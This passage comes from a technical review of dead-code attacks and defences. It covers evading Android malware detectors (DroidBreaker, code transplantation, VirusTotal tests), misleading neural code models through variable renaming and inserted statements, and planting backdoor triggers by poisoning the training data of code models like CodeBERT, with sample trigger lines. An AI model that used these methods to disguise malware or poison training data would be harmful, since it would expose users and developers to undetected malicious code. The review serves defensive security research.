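Pierazzi and colleagues excluded these failures from the success rate because they came from bugs in a research prototype, not a limit of the method. This is reasonable for testing whether the classifiers can resist the attack, but an attacker with the same tool could not have disguised every app. Counting the failures as unsuccessful attacks lowers the success rate to between 73.3% and 89.5%. Failures were more common when the attack had to change more features.

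Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended, but this took little extra effort because one slice can bring in many features at once. The altered apps were similar in size and complexity for both classifiers, and mostly within the normal range for benign apps. Counting changed features therefore overestimated the protection Sec-SVM gave.

Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers installed and started them on an emulated phone, which they acknowledged was only a basic test. When Scano and colleagues re-tested the attack in 2026, they found apps that installed correctly but failed when run.

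This attack only adds features, so a monotonic classifier would in principle block it, though with some loss of accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues suggested the reverse attack, transplanting a small amount of malicious code into a benign app. They left open whether this could evade a monotonic classifier, and did not try it because they had no collection of apps with the malicious parts marked.

### Survival without execution

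After each transplantation, Pierazzi and colleagues checked whether the optimiser in Soot, the bytecode tool on which FlowDroid is based, had recognised and deleted the opaque predicates. It did neither in any of the altered apps, because it could not prove that the conditions were false. The transplanted code therefore survived a real cleaning step without running, which contradicts the rule that adversarial code must execute to survive.

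The 100% evasion rate does not depend on this check, because DREBIN extracts features without first removing dead code. The opaque predicates would matter only if a defender added a cleaning step. Soot's optimiser is also a fairly weak test of them, since its developers built it to improve ordinary programs. Pierazzi and colleagues did not test a tool designed to find opaque predicates, such as one that combines symbolic execution with a solver. Such a tool might remove some of the slices if it could extract the formulas and prove that they had no solution.

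## Whether Android detectors should be expected to remove dead code

An attack only has to survive the preprocessing that detectors do. Scano and colleagues object that researchers often call dead code removal trivial, although no machine-learning malware detector does it. They also think it is harder than it sounds, because live code in an Android app can look unreachable. They therefore would not require attacks to survive preprocessing.

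Callbacks and reflection cause much of this confusion. A callback is a function that Android itself calls, for instance when the user taps a button, so the app may contain no call to it. Reflection lets an app look up a class or function by name while running, and static analysis often cannot determine which name the app will use.

### Testing whether modified apps still work

Scano and colleagues care more about whether a modified app keeps its original behaviour. Most earlier researchers had checked little more than whether it installed and started. Scano's team ran both the original and modified versions on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently on an emulator. One tool operated both versions in the same systematic way while another recorded their calls to security-related Android functions. A modified app passed if it did not crash, ran none of the injected code, and repeated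 every monitored call from the original run.

Suppose the original app reads the contacts and then connects to a server, while the modified version only reads the contacts. The modified app would pass a test for crashes but fail this one. But each run lasted only a few minutes, so the test could miss damage to functions that start later, and an app that behaves partly at random could fail without being broken.

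The researchers tested their own attack, DroidBreaker, against three earlier ones. One was the transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. ADE, from 2020, adds or disguises individual parts of an app, and AdvDroidZero, from 2023, transplants benign code without any knowledge of the detector. The last two columns cover a random sample of up to 50 apps per attack:

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without crashing | Kept its behaviour |
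|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The figures for ADE come from apps that its developers had released, because it could not build any from the new collection.

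The published transplantation tool built four apps that evaded DREBIN and none that evaded Sec-SVM. Soot could not insert code at the opaque predicate, and a small change to the condition fixed this. All 100 apps then installed, but none of the 50 in the sample ran, because FlowDroid had added malformed copies of Android's own classes. With those removed, all 50 ran. The paper's table lists 32 that kept their behaviour, while its text gives 38. Scano and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the opaque predicates.

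The original researchers' apps may still have worked when they tested them, because the tool is very sensitive to the versions of the Android software around it. Scano's team had to try several combinations even after contacting the tool's developers. But the re-test shows that successfully installing an app is weak evidence that it works.

### DroidBreaker's results

DroidBreaker adds individual calls, web addresses, permissions and components to an app. It also disguises what is already there by renaming classes, encrypting text and making calls through reflection. Before attacking, it builds the app with all the candidate changes. If the build fails, it splits the changes into smaller groups and rebuilds until it finds the ones responsible.

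Four of the 50 apps in the sample failed the behaviour test. Two of them also broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changing anything, and the recording tool could not fully trace the other two.

The attack always succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. It changed an average of 1 feature to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM, compared with 20.7 and 26.6 for the repaired transplantation attack. The apps grew by an average of 0.17%, compared with about 24% for transplantation.

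The researchers also tested DroidBreaker without access to the detectors' internals. With ten queries per app, it succeeded on 96% of apps from 2018 and 85% of apps from 2020 to 2022. AdvDroidZero's rates were 68.5% and 11%. These rates count broken apps as successes, so the researchers also multiplied them by the share of apps that kept their behaviour, which lowers DroidBreaker's rates by about a twelfth and AdvDroidZero's by almost half.

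They then submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, again with ten queries each. An Android app needs a valid digital signature, so anyone who modifies one has to sign it again. This alone changes the file's fingerprint, and the researchers measured its effect separately:

| Version | Average share of about 70 engines that detected it |
|---|---|
| Original | 27% |
| Signed again, otherwise unchanged | 22% |
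| Modified by DroidBreaker | 13% |

Re-signing the apps reduced detections by about 18%, and the full attack reduced them by about 50%. The effect of re-signing varied widely between malware families. It lowered the average number of detections from 23 to 14 for the Joker family, but only from 22 to 21 for Zdtad.

These results show a practical threat to current scanners, but not how much of it comes from dead code. Renaming, encryption and reflection all change live code, and dead-code elimination would leave those changes in place.

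### Detectors that already discard code

The claim that no detector cleans its input is too strong, because at least one does a limited form of reachability analysis. Scano and colleagues cite DREBIN and MaMaDroid as examples of detectors that do no cleaning, but only DREBIN fits. *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that creates an artificial starting point for all the ways Android can launch the app, then builds a graph of the calls reachable from it. Functions outside this graph contribute nothing to the features.

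MaMaDroid sorts an app's calls into groups, such as Java or Google functions, and computes how often a call in one group leads to a call in another. Useless calls can change these proportions substantially, although Onwuzurike and colleagues argued that they would hardly change them. For example, if three of the four calls from one group go to Java functions, the Java share is 75%. If an attacker adds four calls from that group to Google functions, the Java share falls to 37.5%.

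In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) added calls that never run and evaded 32 detectors, including versions of MaMaDroid, with an average success rate of about 99.9%. DroidBreaker evaded MaMaDroid every time. MaMaDroid's filter can leave out a function that nothing calls, but it does not remove a dead call inside a function it treats as reachable.

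Some newer detectors discard much more. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LAMD*, use a language model to judge apps, and an app is usually too large for the model to read whole. Their tool therefore looks for calls from a list of suspicious functions, such as those that send data. It works backwards from each one and keeps only the instructions that affect the call's arguments or whether it happens. This is called backward slicing. In the following program, the suspicious call is `send`:

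```
name = read_contact();
colour = pick_colour();
show(colour);
send(name);
```

The slice contains only the first and last lines. The two middle lines run and have a visible effect, so dead-code elimination would keep them, but they do not affect `send`. Slicing can therefore discard transplanted benign code even if the tool cannot resolve the opaque predicate in front of it. However, slicing depends on a list of suspicious calls. If an attacker calls `send` through reflection, the tool may not recognise the call and will have no starting point for the slice.

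In *MARD*, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide when to request such slices. They say that slicing removes dead code and filters out deceptive injections. Analysing a complex app costs less than $0.10. They tested the detector on apps from different years and collections, but not on apps modified to evade it. At least two detectors therefore discard irrelevant code, but neither result shows how well this works against an attacker who expects it.

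### Code that only looks dead

Ordinary Android developers remove dead code all the time. The standard tool, R8, shrinks an app while the developer is building it. As Pai and Weiss (2025) explain in *Configure and troubleshoot R8 Keep Rules*, R8 follows the direct calls in the code and deletes whatever they do not reach. This goes wrong when an app uses reflection:

```
screen = find_class(read_setting("start_screen"));
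open(screen);
```

An app may open whichever class is named in a setting, such as `Clock`. R8 finds no direct use of `Clock` and may delete it, in which case the app crashes when it tries to open the class. Android Developers' *About keep rules* warns of the same problem when C or C++ code in an app calls a Java function, because that call also looks up the function by name.

The developer can prevent the crash with a keep rule, which tells R8 what it must not remove:

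```
-keep class com.example.Clock { *; }
```

R8 comes with rules for standard components such as screens and background services, and many libraries supply their own. Pai and Weiss advise developers to make the remaining rules as narrow as possible, since a rule that covers a whole package also preserves all the dead code in it.

A malware detector could use R8's standard rules too, but it receives only the finished app, and the developer's own rules are in the project files. Without them, it has to infer which classes the app will look up by name, and a malware developer has no reason to help. Mistakes are also harder to catch. When R8 removes live code, a developer who tests the app may notice the crash and add a rule. Nothing crashes when a detector deletes live code from its own copy of an app, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

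### What a wrong deletion costs

In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) measured how often static tools overlook live code. They applied 13 tools to 1,000 apps from 2023, then fed each app random input for five minutes and recorded which functions ran. In the 126 apps that every tool could process, the tools missed an average of 61% of the functions that ran. The true share is probably higher, because the random input reached only a small part of each app.

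Callbacks were a major cause of missed functions. For example, an app can start a background task by calling `execute`, and Android then runs the app's function `doInBackground`. The app never calls that function directly, so a tool has to know how Android handles such tasks to find it. If the tool misses one function like this, it may also miss hundreds of others that the function calls, directly or indirectly.

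More precise analysis missed more of the functions that ran. FlowDroid's broadest setting included 66% of the functions in the apps' own code and missed an average of 1,294 functions that ran, counting those in libraries. Its most precise setting included only 12% and missed an average of 1,965. A defender who chose the precise setting would remove more of an attacker's dead code but also more code that the program runs.

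Removing dead code may remove the malicious part of an app. The Android malware Scylla uses an Android scheduling service to start its harmful code only under certain conditions. Samhi and colleagues found that only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to the point where that code starts. A detector that relied on any of the other nine to identify dead code would delete the harmful code and then judge what was left. An attacker could exploit this by starting malicious code in a way the tool cannot trace.

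Speed is another difficulty, since on average the tools could process only 58% of the apps within an hour.

These figures support the objection that removing unused functions from Android apps is error-prone, but they do not show that every cleaner would make as many mistakes. The 13 tools serve other purposes, such as finding data leaks, and the developers who replied to the researchers said they had not aimed to cover every function. A cleaner can also keep any function that might be used.

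### What a cautious cleaner could still remove

Some dead code is much easier to identify. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, a 2017 study of attacks on Android detectors, describes adding features either in code after a return instruction or in a function that nothing calls. Reflection makes the second kind risky to delete, because the app might look up the function by name. But calling a function by name still runs it from the beginning, so code after an unconditional return stays dead as long as nothing jumps to it. A cleaner can check this by examining only that function.

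The same applies to the calls that DroidBreaker adds. The example that Scano and colleagues give works like this:

```
ready = 1;
if (ready == 0) {
    show_clock();
}
```

Constant propagation is enough to resolve the condition, and dead-code elimination can then delete the call. DroidBreaker also adds disabled components to the manifest that have no corresponding code. A cleaner could compare the manifest with the app's classes and ignore these entries. Current detectors may not take these steps, but the difficulty of handling callbacks and reflection does not explain why.

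### When cleaning changes the verdict

Even a correct deletion can affect a classifier trained on uncleaned programs. Su and Alhanahnah (2023), in *Unleashing The Adversarial Facet of Software Debloating*, studied debloating, which removes parts of a program that a particular user does not need. They debloated 28 malicious programs by hand and submitted the original and debloated versions to VirusTotal. Fewer engines detected the debloated version for 14 of the 18 source-code programs and all ten machine-code programs. For one Python program, removing a banner and the instructions for use reduced detections from 15 to 0.

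This tests dead-code elimination only indirectly, because the programs were not Android apps and the researchers also removed live code, including some of the commands the malware could carry out. In the machine-code programs, they replaced unwanted instructions with no-ops, which added junk as well as removing code. Some detections may also have disappeared just because the file had changed, as happened when Scano's team re-signed apps.

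The study still shows that detectors can rely on parts of a program that are not essential to its harmful behaviour. If a cleaner deletes those parts just before classification, the detector may miss malware it would otherwise have caught. As with unused permissions, the defender therefore has to clean the training programs too, so that the detector learns from features that remain after cleaning.

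### What to require of an attack

Li and colleagues also develop attacks, but they take the opposite position from Scano's team. They require an attack to withstand static analysis and not to depend entirely on unreachable code, because defenders can easily detect and filter useless calls. The calls they add never run either, but they place each one after an instruction that always causes an error, which they describe as a variant of an opaque predicate.

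The right requirement depends on what the researcher wants to find out. An attack that succeeds only because nobody cleans the input is a real threat to the detectors in use today, and DroidBreaker's results on VirusTotal are good evidence of such a threat. But the attack's success rate may fall once a defender adds even a simple cleaning step, so its success does not show that cleaning would be useless. To test whether cleaning helps, researchers would have to retrain the detector on cleaned apps and repeat the attack.

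Scano and colleagues say they could harden DroidBreaker against cleaning with techniques from earlier attacks, but their re-test suggests that this could make DroidBreaker less reliable. The opaque predicate in the transplantation attack stopped most of the apps from building, and even after both repairs it may have changed how some of them behaved. A cleaning step that attackers know how to defeat can therefore still be useful if defeating it breaks some of their malware.

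## Unused statements that mislead neural models of source code

The detectors discussed so far mostly classify finished programs. Neural models can also analyze source code to help people understand or check it. One such model, code2vec, predicts the name of a method (Java's term for a function) from its body. For a method that sorts a list, it should predict `sort`. Other models look for likely bugs. In the VarMisuse task, the model receives a program with one variable blanked out and picks the missing variable from a few candidates. If its choice differs from the programmer's, the programmer may have made a mistake.

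These models depend heavily on names. Programmers usually choose names that describe what a variable holds, so a name is a good clue to what the code does. But the program runs the same way whatever its variables are called, so an attacker can change the names without changing the behaviour.

### Why an unused variable changes the answer

The code2vec model parses a method into a tree whose leaves are names and values, and breaks the tree into paths between pairs of leaves. It converts each path and the leaves at its ends into numbers, combines them in a weighted average, and picks the label that best fits the result. It does not check whether the program uses a variable, so an unused declaration still adds paths. If the model strongly associates the variable's name with one label, these paths can outweigh all the others.

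Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, demonstrated this on a short sorting method, which code2vec labelled `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. They added one line at the end:

```
int upperhexdigits;
```

The model now predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%. This association probably arises because code that escapes special characters, for instance in web addresses, often uses hexadecimal digits. Another declaration, `int introsorter = 0;`, made the model label several unrelated methods `sort`. Such reusable additions were rare; most additions worked only in the method they were made for.

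### Choosing a name with gradients

The researchers found these names with a technique called DAMP. Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the desired one. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, so the attacker needs a copy of the model or a good imitation.

A name is not a number that can go up or down a little. For code2vec, DAMP represents it as a list v with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. It then computes

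v′ = v − η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y),

where c is the program, θ the model's weights, y the label the attacker wants, J the loss for that label and η the size of the step. The name with the largest entry in v′ is the next one to try. Suppose the vocabulary has four names, the variable is currently called `x`, and η is 1:

| Name | Entry in v | Gradient | Entry in v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
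| `total` | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| `clock` | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| `hexdigits` | 0 | −1.6 | 1.6 |

DAMP would try `hexdigits`. The gradient gives only an estimate, so DAMP runs the model on the altered program and, if the predicted label is still not one the attacker wants, repeats the calculation from the new name. The search takes a few seconds at most.

The attacker can use this method to rename an existing variable throughout the program. To attack with dead code, the attacker declares an unused variable with a random name and searches for a better name in the same way. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer increases the loss for the correct label instead of reducing the loss for a chosen label.

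### Renaming compared with unused declarations

The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 94% for causing any wrong prediction and up to 89% for causing a chosen one. Both figures come from renaming variables, and the 89% is for the easiest of ten target labels. Unused declarations were less effective:

| Attacker's goal for code2vec | Renaming | Unused declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong name | 94.0% | 78.2% |
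| `mergeFrom`, the easiest target | 89.6% | 77.4% |
| `run` | 48.5% | 22.4% |
| Average of the ten targets | 38.5% | 17.2% |

Yefet and colleagues suspect that renaming a variable works better than adding an unused one because an existing variable usually occurs in several places, while the unused one occurs only once. Still, adding one unused declaration with a carefully chosen name changed most predictions, and randomly chosen names changed 45.1% of them with the same number of attempts.

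The researchers tested only renaming on VarMisuse. It made one model choose wrongly 42% of the time and another 16%. Both models represent the program as a graph and choose between a few variables, whereas code2vec chooses from about 200,000 method names. In one example, renaming a variable in one method made the model fill a blank in another method with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. The resulting program would compile but contain a bug.

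### Defences that hide names

Yefet and colleagues tested several defences on code2vec. The simplest replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol, either only when the model is in use or during training as well. Another hides only the name least like the other names and values in the method, and only if the difference exceeds a threshold. They also tried adversarial training, brief retraining on altered programs (fine-tuning), and a smaller vocabulary.

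The table gives each defence's F1 score on unaltered programs, which combines how many of the model's answers are correct with how many of the correct answers it finds. The undefended model scores 100 because the researchers tested only methods that it had labelled correctly. The other columns show how often the attack caused any wrong prediction:

| Defence | F1 without attack | Renaming | Unused declaration |
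|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Hide all names, no retraining | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all names, with retraining | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide the most unusual name | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on altered programs | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

The paper reports the undefended rate for unused declarations as 77.2% in this test and 78.2% in its main results. The selective filter looks like the best trade-off for anyone who cannot retrain the model, but the attacker in this test did not know about it. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for a misleading name that resembles the others.

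None of these defences deletes any code. Ordinary dead-code elimination would delete `int upperhexdigits;` because nothing reads the variable, and the defender would not have to hide any useful names. If the original method contained no dead code, the cleaned version would be identical to it and the model would give its original answer.

Yefet and colleagues mention this defence but do not test it, objecting that no method can detect all unreachable code. That is true, but it does not protect their attack, because the declaration they add is reachable. A tool can show that the declaration is unused by checking that the method never mentions the name again. To keep it in place, an attacker would need something harder to analyse, such as an opaque predicate.

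Dead-code elimination does nothing against renaming. The renamed variable is still live, because the program reads its value just as before.

### Borrowed and generated dead code

Later attacks added more than a declaration. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) describes ALERT, which renames variables, and CARROT, which also inserts hand-written dead code behind conditions such as `if(false)`, which a compiler can resolve immediately. DIP, which CheolWon Na and two colleagues published in 2023, inserts statements from other programs as dead code and doesn't need access to the model's gradients. CODA, from the same year, borrows from programs whose label differs from that of the program under attack, and also changes names.

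Borrowed code can look out of place. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, instead had a language model write one to four harmless lines to suit the surrounding code. Their attack, Strike, asks for lines that resemble a programmer's temporary checks, like these:

```
int remaining = limit - count;
boolean empty = remaining == 0;
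```

Strike generates ten versions of each altered block and keeps the five most similar to the original. Using the confidence scores the target model returns, it searches for the combination that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. If dead code is not enough, Strike rewrites loops and conditions, then reorders independent statements, then renames variables and functions. It stops as soon as the attack succeeds.

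The researchers attacked three models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, on three tasks. Strike made them misjudge whether two pieces of code do the same thing 35.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for CODA. On vulnerability detection it succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for CODA, but those detectors were already weak, classifying only 64–65% of unaltered programs correctly. On the third task, summarising code in words, an attack counted as successful if the summary's score for overlap with a reference text fell to zero, which could also happen to a good summary that used different words.

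Duan and colleagues did not measure dead code alone, but they repeated the attack with some of the steps left out. These are the average success rates over the three tasks:

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| Without dead code | 67.0% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| Only renaming | 63.0% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Everything except renaming | 28.9% | 29.3% | 37.5% |

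Leaving out dead code lowered the success rate by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points. The last row combines dead code with the other structural changes, so dead code alone would probably have succeeded less often than that row shows. Renaming accounted for most of the success, as it had in DAMP.

To make sure that the dead code was harmless, the researchers checked that the new lines did not change existing variables, call functions or redirect the program, and 98.72% of the variants with dead code passed. These same properties make the lines easy to delete. In the example above, nothing reads `empty`, and once a cleaner removes that line, nothing reads `remaining` either. Duan and colleagues did not test such a cleaner, but the version of their attack without dead code succeeded 58–67% of the time, mostly through renaming, which gives a rough idea of what an attacker could still achieve against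 one.

In a test of fine-tuning as a defence, vulnerability detectors fine-tuned on Strike's examples correctly classified 65–72% of another set of programs that Strike had altered, and lost no accuracy on unaltered programs. Because this set was fixed, the result does not show how the fine-tuned detectors would cope with an attacker who searched again for weaknesses in them.

### Changing live conditions instead

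Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, deliberately avoided dead code. They assumed that an attacker wants to get a vulnerable function accepted into a shared software project, where both analysis tools and human reviewers may notice code that does nothing. A detector may also learn to ignore irrelevant parts of a program. Their attack, NatGVD, therefore rewrites conditions, loops and assignments that the program uses. For example, it can turn this:

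```
if (ready) {
    show_clock();
} else {
    show_date();
}
```

into this:

```
if (!ready) {
    show_date();
} else {
    show_clock();
}
```

NatGVD can also convert `for` loops to `while` loops and back, split a condition into several tests, swap the two sides of a comparison, or break a calculation into steps. It leaves existing names alone. The researchers chose these changes because they alter a program's graph, which shows how its parts depend on each other and in what order they can run. Four of the five detectors they attacked use information of this kind. The attacker sees only the verdict, without a confidence score, and the attack counts as successful if any altered version of a vulnerable function passes as safe:

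| Detector | One change in one place | All tested combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul (no graph) | 1.8% | 2.1% |

These rates are far below Strike's, but Strike used confidence scores to guide its search, could rename variables, and attacked different detectors on different programs. The comparison therefore does not show that live changes are inherently weaker than dead code. LineVul's result suggests that changes designed for a graph have little effect on a model that reads the program as text.

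Dead-code elimination would leave these changes to live code in place. The researchers tested two other defences. Combining three detectors by vote reduced the evasion rate to 16.9% but produced 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone. Adversarial training reduced evasion of ReGVD from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the test set contained only 40 functions, so evasions fell from 19 to 3. The training set also had to almost double in size.

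All ten people with a computing background who looked at short examples of NatGVD's changes found the code natural, but they did not review whole functions. NatGVD doubled the number of lines on average, which a reviewer might well question even if each line looked ordinary.

### Normalising source code before a model reads it

Broader normalisation could undo many of NatGVD's changes, for instance by converting every loop to one kind and swapping negated branches back. Rath and colleagues did not test this. A split condition would be harder to undo, because the attack may have copied the code that depends on it.

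Wang and colleagues' work on authorship classifiers provides the best evidence that normalisation works on source code. Under attack, classifiers trained on normalised programs were over 45% more accurate than those trained adversarially. This figure covers all the normalisation tool's rewrites together, so it does not show how much deleting dead code contributed.

Undoing renaming requires a separate step. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell which model wrote a program, includes a normaliser that removes comments, standardises the layout, and renames local variables and parameters to `v_0`, `v_1` and so on. A cleaner that numbers variables this way should delete unused ones first. Otherwise, an attacker can shift every later number by one by declaring an unused variable at the top of a method.

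Even this normaliser keeps the text in strings, where an attacker could still put misleading words. An early version also missed some names, and the next broke certain import statements. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that lighter cleaning, which strips comments and compiler directives, leaves renamed variables and dead branches unchanged.

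Renaming everything can also remove information that the model needs. Consider two methods:

```
int area(int width, int height) { return width * height; }
int tax(int price, int rate)    { return price * rate; }
```

After normalisation, both bodies read `return v_0 * v_1;`, so a model that predicts a method's name from its body must give the same answer for both. If 60% of such methods are called `area` and 40% `tax`, the model can be right at most 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues left names unchanged for a similar reason. Hiding all names lowered code2vec's F1 score by about a tenth, even after retraining. Numbered names might reduce the score less, because they still show which occurrences belong to the same variable.

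A defender can also keep the names but make the model's verdict depend less on any one of them. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) presents EnBecoMe, a defence that randomly alters the program without changing its behaviour before the model classifies it. EnBecoMe needs no retraining and can guarantee that changing up to a certain number of names will not affect the verdict. That number averages 1.63, so the guarantee would often cover DAMP, which renames one variable, but an attack like Strike can rename many.

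Slicing, which the Android detector LAMD uses, can also be applied to source code. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a vulnerability detector in which one language model writes a query for the kind of flaw it suspects. A program-analysis tool uses the query to extract the relevant code, and a second model classifies the extracted code. The extraction removed 68% to 91% of the code, depending on the collection of programs. On programs from a collection not used in training, the detector was 60% accurate, compared with 51% for the best of four earlier detectors.

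Slicing could remove an unused declaration and anything else that does not affect the suspected flaw. However, the robustness tests added code that never runs to slices that had already been extracted, so they do not show whether slicing would have removed it. Slicing can also discard the evidence of a flaw. Three security experts examined 25 cases that the detector had misclassified, and in 40% of them the query targeted the wrong kind of flaw.

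## Dead code as a hidden trigger in training data

The attacks on source-code models described so far mislead a model that has already been trained. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can instead introduce the mistake during training. Suppose a company is training a model to label functions "vulnerable" or "safe". The attacker adds the same unusual line to some vulnerable functions, labels them "safe" and publishes them. If the company trains on these examples, the model learns that the line means "safe". It still classifies ordinary code as well as a model trained without them, so the usual tests miss the problem, but the attacker can now get other vulnerable functions labelled "safe" by adding the line. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, the line its trigger, and the planting of such examples data poisoning.

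Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, proposed dead code as a trigger. This is one of theirs, in Python:

```
if random() < 0:
    print("fail")
```

The function `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, so the message never appears. The two lines fit into almost any function without breaking it. Programmers have no reason to write them, so ordinary users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, and the model gets a clear signal to learn from. The attacker also doesn't have to search for a new change for each program, which most evasion attacks require.

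The training examples never run, so only the program that the attacker later submits has to work. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) even allows triggers that change what a training program does, because a defender has no effective way to check for such changes.

### How well the backdoors work

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested backdoors on models that predict a method's name from its body, using about 500,000 methods each in Java and Python. They describe a backdoor as a function t that adds the trigger to a program x and a function r that turns the correct answer y into the one the attacker wants. The backdoor's success rate on a model F is the probability that F(t(x)) = r(y).

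In the simplest version, the attacker always wants the same answer, `create entry`. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the models gave that answer for 93.6% to 99.9% of the methods with a trigger, and their F1 scores on ordinary methods changed by at most 1.1 points. The results were similar when the researchers generated a different piece of dead code for each example. Each piece combined an `if` or a `while`, a function such as `sin` or `sqrt`, and a comparison that always fails, and the models learned this general pattern.

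Answers that depended on the program were harder for the models to learn. When the attacker wanted the model to put `new` in front of the correct name, poisoning 10% of the data gave success rates of 59% to 70% in Java but only about 17% in Python. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023) had similar trouble in *TrojanedCM* with a trigger meant to reverse the model's answer. They got much better results by poisoning only defective programs, so that the trigger always meant "not defective".

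Li and colleagues built a tool called CodePoisoner and tested it on three tasks: finding defects, recognising clones (pieces of code that do the same thing) and repairing faulty code. Their dead code consisted of single lines such as `int ret_val_ = 1726;`, a variable that nothing reads. They poisoned 2% of the training data:

| Task and measure | Model | Backdoor success | Clean score before poisoning | Clean score after |
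|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects (accuracy) | TextCNN | 99.8% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| Defects (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 99.4% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Clones (F1) | LSTM | 99.9% | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| Clones (F1) | CodeBERT | 100% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Repair (exact match) | Transformer | 99.96% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Repair (exact match) | CodeBERT | 99.9% | 15.4% | 15.8% |

The defect detectors were right only about 60% of the time on ordinary code, yet they learned the trigger almost perfectly, because one unusual line is much easier to recognise than a defect.

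### Two places to clean

A defender can apply dead-code elimination at two points. If the defender cleans the training data, the trigger disappears from the poisoned examples, so the model never learns to link it to the wrong labels. Those labels remain and may reduce accuracy somewhat, but they no longer give the attacker a way to control the model. If the defender instead cleans each program just before passing it to the model, the backdoor stays in the model, but the trigger that would activate it is gone.

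People who download a finished model usually can't clean its training data, so they have only the second option. Backdoors in such a model are also hard to detect. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* reports that a test that had revealed backdoors in the weights of image classifiers did not work on code models. Hussain and colleagues published 72 clean and poisoned models so that others could develop better tests.

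Many of the published triggers are easy to delete. Nothing reads `ret_val_`, and a compiler can determine that the assertion `-15 <= 0`, which Hussain and colleagues used, is always true. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi argued that conditions with mathematical functions would survive, since the LLVM-based compiler Clang cannot determine that `sin(x) < -2` is always false. A solver-based Java verification tool also failed to prove it.

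The generated triggers are simpler than that example. Their conditions apply a function to a fixed number, as in `sin(0.52) == -28`, so a cleaner can calculate the value and compare. For `random()`, the cleaner instead needs the range of possible results. A cautious cleaner would delete the test and the message but keep the call, because each call to `random()` changes the random numbers that the program draws later. Every poisoned example would still contain a stray `random()`, and the model could learn that as the trigger instead. If the same cleaner processed the attacker's program at the time of use, it would leave the same call there, and the backdoor would still work.

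Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did not test this kind of cleaner. Most later researchers have tried to find the poisoned examples and discard them entirely, which also removes the wrong labels.

### Finding poisoned examples by their effect on a model

One method, called spectral signatures, first trains a model on the suspect data. It then takes the list of numbers R(x) by which the model represents each program internally. Poisoned programs share a trigger, so their lists tend to differ from the average R̄ in similar ways. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found the ten directions in which the lists varied most, arranged them as the rows of a matrix V, and gave each program the outlier score

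s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̄)Vᵀ‖.

They discarded the programs with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as they believed to be poisoned, and trained the model again. These are the results for code2seq, a model that works on paths through a program's syntax tree, much as code2vec does:

| Data poisoned | Trigger | Poisoned examples discarded | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
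| 1% | Fixed | 64.5% | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | Varied | 34.2% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| 5% | Fixed | 96.9% | 97.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | Varied | 96.0% | 96.9% | 31.6% |

Discarding two thirds of the poisoned examples barely weakened the backdoor, because the model could still learn it from the rest. The method's success also depends on which internal numbers the defender uses. With another choice on the same model, it found at most 17.6% of the poisoned examples in these four tests. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (2025) notes that recent studies question how well the method suits code models.

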